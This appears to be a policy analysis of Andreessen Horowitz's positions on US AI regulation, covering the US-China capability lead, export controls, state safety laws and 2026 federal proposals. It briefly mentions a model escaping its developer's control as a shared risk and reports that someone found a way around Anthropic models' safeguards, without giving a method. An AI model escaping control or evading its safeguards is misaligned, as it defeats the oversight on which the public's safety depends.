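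Whether regulation would help China depends on Chinese politics, which American advocates often discuss without much knowledge. Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that people in the industry kept telling him "Now, I'm not a China expert, but…" before defending a strategy that rests on what China will do. They assume that China will refuse to slow down whatever the United States does. But China's decision might depend on what the United States offers in return, in which case the argument would not apply to an agreement binding both countries.

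### How large the lead is

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so researchers can estimate the American lead by measuring how long ago a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Using a general index of capability, Raschka found that the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. The group reports a longer lag for cybersecurity in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), which compares closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks models can complete. A LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, uses 17 benchmarks and separates those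 with public questions from those with private ones.

| Source | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
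| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different times. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, but the lag has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. Barry's figure predates that release, and Epoch's four months is an average over most of a year. The lag also varies by subject, and a laboratory that has caught up in general tasks may still be weak at breaking into computers. The split between public and private benchmarks suggests that the choice of test matters too. Developers can train on questions they have seen, or on very similar ones, so public tests probably make the trailing models look better than they are.

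All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which applies to both countries. The figures reasonably suggest an American lead of three to ten months, nearer three for general ability and nearer ten on tests that developers could not prepare for. That lead would survive a testing period of a few weeks but not a long pause by the United States alone.

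Boyle's explanation of how China keeps up complicates step 3. If Chinese developers advance largely by copying, then a slower America would slow them down too, by giving them less to copy. They could narrow the gap but would find it hard to pull ahead. Speed would still have some value, since a three-month delay amounts to a larger difference in ability when models are improving quickly. But in her account theft does more to erode America's lead, and developers can act against theft directly. SB 1047 would have required them to protect covered models from it. A thief who obtained a model's weights could erase the whole lead in a day, so a security duty that delayed developers by two weeks would be a small sacrifice if it worked. However, it would not stop a rival from training on a model's answers, and companies already have good commercial reasons to guard their weights.

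### What a smaller lead would cost

There is some evidence for the military half of step 4. Gioino reports that the Pentagon confirmed Anthropic's Claude Opus was key to its preparations for the strike on Iran shortly before the 2026 summit. But the armed forces gain from a three-month lead only if they can adopt a new model in less than three months. At the time of the Karp session, the government was threatening to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not accept military use of its models for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon later applied the label, and a federal appeals court upheld it in September 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). Such a contract dispute can keep a leading model out of the Pentagon for longer than the measured lead.

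This makes Boyle's proposals on procurement more convincing than her objection to safety rules. Auchincloss made a similar point when he told her that the Department of Defense should be a "good, reliable, expeditious customer".

Her description of AI as zero-sum also leaves out some of the risks that safety rules are meant to reduce. Military advantage is more or less zero-sum, but an engineered pathogen or a model that escapes its developer's control could harm both countries, whichever one was ahead. A rule could be worth losing a few weeks of the American lead, but only if it made such a disaster less likely.

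### Export controls and open-weight models

Export controls are regulation too, and their purpose is to slow China. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Chinese laboratories had been using chips abroad that they could not import. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026). That would be a far larger effect than anyone has shown for a safety rule. Chip controls may also push China to build its own chips, and they had not stopped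 Moonshot's Kimi from coming within about three months of the frontier. But American chip and data-centre companies bear the cost of the controls, so anyone who supports the controls already accepts that burdening American business can strengthen the American position.

The firm has been cautious on the subject. McCune told a16z's podcast that his team had spent most of its time on rules for models rather than chip controls. He said many people thought the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports worldwide, was too restrictive. In principle, he supported limits on American investment in Chinese companies. He was speaking more than a year before the November rule, so his remarks do not show whether a16z supports it.

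The firm takes a much stronger position on open-weight models. Ramaswamy and Perault want these models to keep the exemption from export controls that open-source software has long had, and they want government agencies to consider buying them. They worry that the world will build on Chinese technology. They report that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and that Chinese open models reached 30% of AI use in some weeks of 2025. The second figure comes from a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that offers developers many competing models. Its customers probably favor cheap open models more than most users do. Midha made the same complaint about Chinese dominance at a Fortune conference in October 2025, but he expected Western companies to recover (Nolan, 2025).

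This contest for users can conflict with the contest for the best model. McCune argues that the more America locks down its products, the more Chinese companies will take foreign markets. But an American company that publishes its weights also gives them to China. The firm replies that China already has comparable models, which is true for many releases. Ergo scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index, so Amazon probably gave Chinese developers little they lacked by releasing it. The same reply would not work for the strongest closed models. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, which led the same index in December 2026, it would give away the lead that Boyle wants to protect.

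## The campaign against state AI laws since 2025

Since 2025, a16z's main aim in AI policy has been federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. Matt Perault and Collin McCune explained the plan on a16z's podcast in September 2025, and Jai Ramaswamy has written much of the case for it with Perault. Boyle has no documented role in the campaign. a16z files the podcast episode under American Dynamism, but she does not speak in it, and McCune describes the firm's American Dynamism policy work as an effort to reform defence procurement.

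### What the firm wants from Congress and the states

Perault wants Congress to govern AI development and the national market. He would leave the states to police harmful conduct within their borders, as they already do with most crimes. A state could, for example, prosecute someone who used AI to commit fraud. He would give enforcement agencies more capacity, train officials to recognise harmful uses, and make clear that using AI is no defence under existing law. He also wants a central public resource that would make computing and data cheaper for startups, along with worker retraining and AI literacy programmes.

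The firm prefers one federal law to fifty state laws because each law adds a fixed compliance cost. If a startup with a $10 million budget needed $50,000 of legal advice for each state's AI law, fifty such laws would cost it $2.5 million, a quarter of its budget. A single federal law might cost it $50,000. Perault says many of the firm's startups have no general counsel, let alone a head of policy. The concern is reasonable, but it applies only to laws that cover the startup and differ enough to need separate work. It is strongest for rules on particular uses, such as hiring software, which a company of five people can easily sell. Yet a16z says states should keep policing harmful uses.

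The firm says that Congress, not the states, should regulate AI development, but its best-known principle is that the law should not regulate development at all. A federal law that overrode state rules on development without replacing them would satisfy both positions. Perault complains that people hear "do not regulate" when he says "regulate use", and McCune says he can't think of a case where the firm argues for zero regulation. But the harmful uses Perault lists are already illegal under consumer protection, civil rights and criminal law. McCune also made the division between federal and state roles less clear when he said the federal framework should cover models and "hopefully how the models can be used".

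Perault and Ramaswamy also make an argument from the Constitution, which lets Congress regulate commerce between states. Courts infer that a state may not impose burdens on out-of-state commerce that far outweigh the benefits to its own residents. Perault thinks some AI bills would fail that test, since a developer in Washington State would bear significant costs to comply with a law in California or New York. He wants legislators to use the test as a guide when they write bills. The test is probably a weak basis for overturning laws, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to a California law on pork, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

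Perault argues that a16z has its own financial reasons to want good rules on how AI is used, because its funds run for ten years and it would lose money if scams turned the public against AI. Johnston (2026) gives some reason to doubt this in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a survey by the watchdog group The Midas Project. He reports that in October 2025 a16z put $1 million into Doublespeed, which uses phones to run thousands of fake social media accounts so that AI-generated advertising looks like posts from ordinary people. The stake is tiny for a firm of this size, but the ten-year horizon evidently did not stop a16z from funding the sort of product that Perault says would hurt it.

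### The failed moratorium and the executive order

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into their budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had opposed the moratorium.

McCune attributed the defeat partly to a mistaken belief that the text would block every state AI law for ten years, a policy he was not sure a16z would fully support. He also said that the budget bill was a partisan package no Democrat would vote for, so one or two Republican senators could defeat the moratorium, and that its supporters, unlike AI safety groups, were badly organised. These reasons explain how a narrow majority could be lost, but they don't explain a 99 to 1 vote very well. The margin somewhat overstates the opposition, since a late compromise had collapsed and senators had little reason to defend a measure that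 was going to fail. Still, better organisation alone would probably not have saved it.

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order threatening to withhold federal funds from states that regulate AI on their own and directing the attorney general to sue to overturn their laws, according to The Daily Upside. The following week a16z offered lawmakers its own ideas for federal legislation. The firm still needed Congress because a president cannot repeal state laws by order, and they stay in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

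Johnston credits a16z with successfully pushing for the order. Senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly made a16z's McCune their first outside call on moves that could affect AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). In March 2026 Trump appointed Marc Andreessen to a new technology council, as ArcaMax reported. Its co-chair was David Sacks, an investor who had been the White House's AI and crypto czar until that month. Sacks is not an a16z partner, though he often makes similar arguments. The firm's access did not lead to a statute, however, and by May a moratorium seemed even less likely to pass than before, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

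### Leading the Future

McCune drew three lessons from the moratorium's defeat: explain the policy better, get companies of all sizes to agree on it, and build a political operation. The third resulted in Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI search company Perplexity.

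Andreessen Horowitz helped found Leading the Future and gave it $50 million, according to Common Dreams. The group is modeled on the crypto industry's Fairshake and supports candidates of both parties, but the firm and its founders have also given $12 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC.

In November 2025, Leading the Future named its first target, Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for large AI developers, and the group promised to spend millions of dollars against him. Whatever the result of the race, any state legislator considering a similar bill could see that sponsoring it might draw similar spending against them.

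John O'Farrell, the first general partner a16z hired, criticized this strategy in a June 2026 New York Times essay, *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*. He alleged that the firm and other investors were giving large sums to committees meant to defeat candidates who want stricter AI rules, according to *Andreessen Horowitz Faces Backlash Over Political Donations Targeting AI Regulation* (Miller, 2026).

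McCune had already answered this kind of criticism on the podcast. He acknowledged the spending but said that effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement whose donors fund much AI safety work, had spent far more over ten years. He gave no figures. He was also comparing a decade of support for think tanks and nonprofits with money meant for elections, and the two buy different kinds of influence even if the first sum is larger.

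### The state laws that passed

Perault said in September 2025 that none of the state bills the firm had expected to pass that year had done so. California's governor signed SB 53 later that month. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers that train a model of that size but have less revenue face lighter duties, including publishing a report when they release the model. Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back the bill, according to Fortune.

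The RAISE Act also uses a $500 million revenue threshold. From 1 January 2027, developers above it must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). SB 315 takes effect at the same time and also applies to large frontier developers. It is the first state law to require them to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

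The California and New York laws impose no direct costs on most startups. If compliance cost $2 million a year, a company at the revenue threshold would spend 0.4% of its revenue on it. A revenue test also burdens a growing challenger less than SB 1047's computing test. A young laboratory could raise a billion dollars and train a frontier model without taking on the main duties until its revenue reached the threshold. SB 53 does not ban the release of a dangerous model, so it gives developers of open-weight models much less reason to stop publishing them.

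Perault replies that lawmakers who assure him a rule "just applies to three or five companies" are assuming that only a few companies will ever build frontier models, whereas a16z wants many to. That is a fair objection to a law that would keep the number small, but as with SB 1047, the cost of compliance is unlikely to determine how many companies reach the frontier.

When Newsom signed SB 53, McCune wrote on X that it had some thoughtful provisions for startups, but he objected that it regulated how companies develop the technology. He thought the bigger danger was the precedent of states taking the lead in governing a national market. Ramaswamy and Perault objected to the worldwide reach of early versions of the RAISE Act. Searches found no specific response from the firm to SB 315.

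McCune's point about precedent is partly right, since two more states did follow California, but their laws are fairly close to California's. A developer that already publishes a framework for California will have done much of the work for New York, although New York requires faster incident reporting and Illinois adds audits. So far the patchwork for frontier developers consists of three similar laws, which mostly burden companies that can afford to comply.

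### The Trump administration's own restrictions

In May 2026 the White House was preparing an order on testing new models before release. Sacks told Trump he feared that voluntary vetting would become a licensing regime in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Trump postponed signing, according to Fortune (2026). The framework the administration eventually adopted let developers submit models for classified tests up to 30 days before release. Techdirt, a technology policy blog, reported complaints that the secrecy would help larger companies. In a discussion hosted by The Cognitive Revolution, Perault had raised a similar concern about SB 813, a California bill that offered developers protection from liability: only the biggest companies might be able to afford to comply.

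The government soon went well beyond voluntary tests. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after someone found a way around their safeguards. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it shut off access for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted organisations, according to RANE (2026). Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was available again on a limited basis by 29 June.

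Executives at frontier AI companies told Politico that this improvised approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. As Constantin (2026) summarised their complaint in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, an industry that had donated heavily to Trump because he promised to leave AI alone now wanted formal rules. Unlike a published duty such as SB 53's, a Friday-night order to switch off a product gives a company no chance to plan.

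Techdirt founder Mike Masnick criticized the investors in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026). He wrote that some who had warned about Biden were now defending Trump's restrictions on models, while others were "conspicuously quiet". Two weeks later he named a16z's founders, who in 2024 had praised Trump's plan to repeal Biden's AI order. Now, he wrote, "it's crickets from Marc and Ben". He concluded that they had cared about access to power, not policy.

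In June Andreessen posted a long satire on X that mocked the cases for and against AI rules and reached no single conclusion, according to Coinlive. On the day of Masnick's second article, a16z posted *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), a conversation in which Andreessen named regulation and policy choices among the biggest barriers to progress. The firm's summary does not mention the orders to Anthropic and OpenAI. In July Steven Sinofsky, also speaking generally, argued on the firm's podcast that existing laws may already cover many AI risks. Searches found no direct criticism from a16z's founders or policy staff of the June restrictions.

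That silence is notable because the restrictions were much closer than any of the three state laws to what the firm says it fears. They controlled access to whole models, regardless of use. McCune had said in 2025 that proposals for export controls on models themselves were "very concerning", though he was mainly worried about open-source models and Anthropic's were closed. Masnick's explanation of the silence is still a guess, because a firm with good access to the White House may prefer to complain in private. His charge also does not fit every Trump ally. Sacks warned publicly that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", referring to Trump's earlier promise to favour innovation.

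The June orders also show a risk of preemption. A single national regulator spares startups from fifty sets of rules, but it can shut down a product nationwide in one evening. Whether startups would benefit from a federal framework depends on its terms and on how much discretion it gives the president.

### The position in December 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January. The publication Transformer reported in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. It added that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the results are not good evidence that voters rejected a16z's position. But the firm has lost the Republican majority it was relying on for preemption.

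The main proposals in Congress would now set minimum duties that states may exceed. Parekh (2026) describes this prospect as "a federal floor, not a ceiling", while a16z wants a ceiling that stops states from going further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

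- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

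Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Perault said in 2025 that few people still wanted a licensing regime. The MONITOR Act would bring back a version of one, requiring a license to release a model but not to develop one.

The large laboratories have also changed sides. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and that the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves if they wished. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he objected to a waiver of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to an approval process that would replace product liability. His defence of product liability is hard to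 reconcile with the position of a16z's Anjney Midha, who had called for no liability at the model layer. If developers face neither approval nor liability, their customers are almost the only check on them.

On 30 November Amodei published a more detailed plan. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) divides it into five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, a speed limit on AI that helps build better AI, and measures to pace the frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brockman, one of Leading the Future's original backers, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

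Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

His point about costs would be right if the law covered those models, but Amodei is proposing rules for frontier laboratories, and a threshold like the $500 million in SB 53 would leave out most makers of small models. The speed limit would also be an odd way to protect an incumbent, since it would mainly delay companies whose models can already help build their successors. The charge is more plausible for the inspections and audits. A new rival approaching the frontier would have far fewer staff than Anthropic to deal with government evaluators, and the established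 laboratories would have had years to help shape the tests.

Searches found no response from a16z to Amodei's plan by 5 December, five days after he published it. The firm would probably object most to the power to block training, since it resembles the permit system that McCune compared to nuclear regulation.
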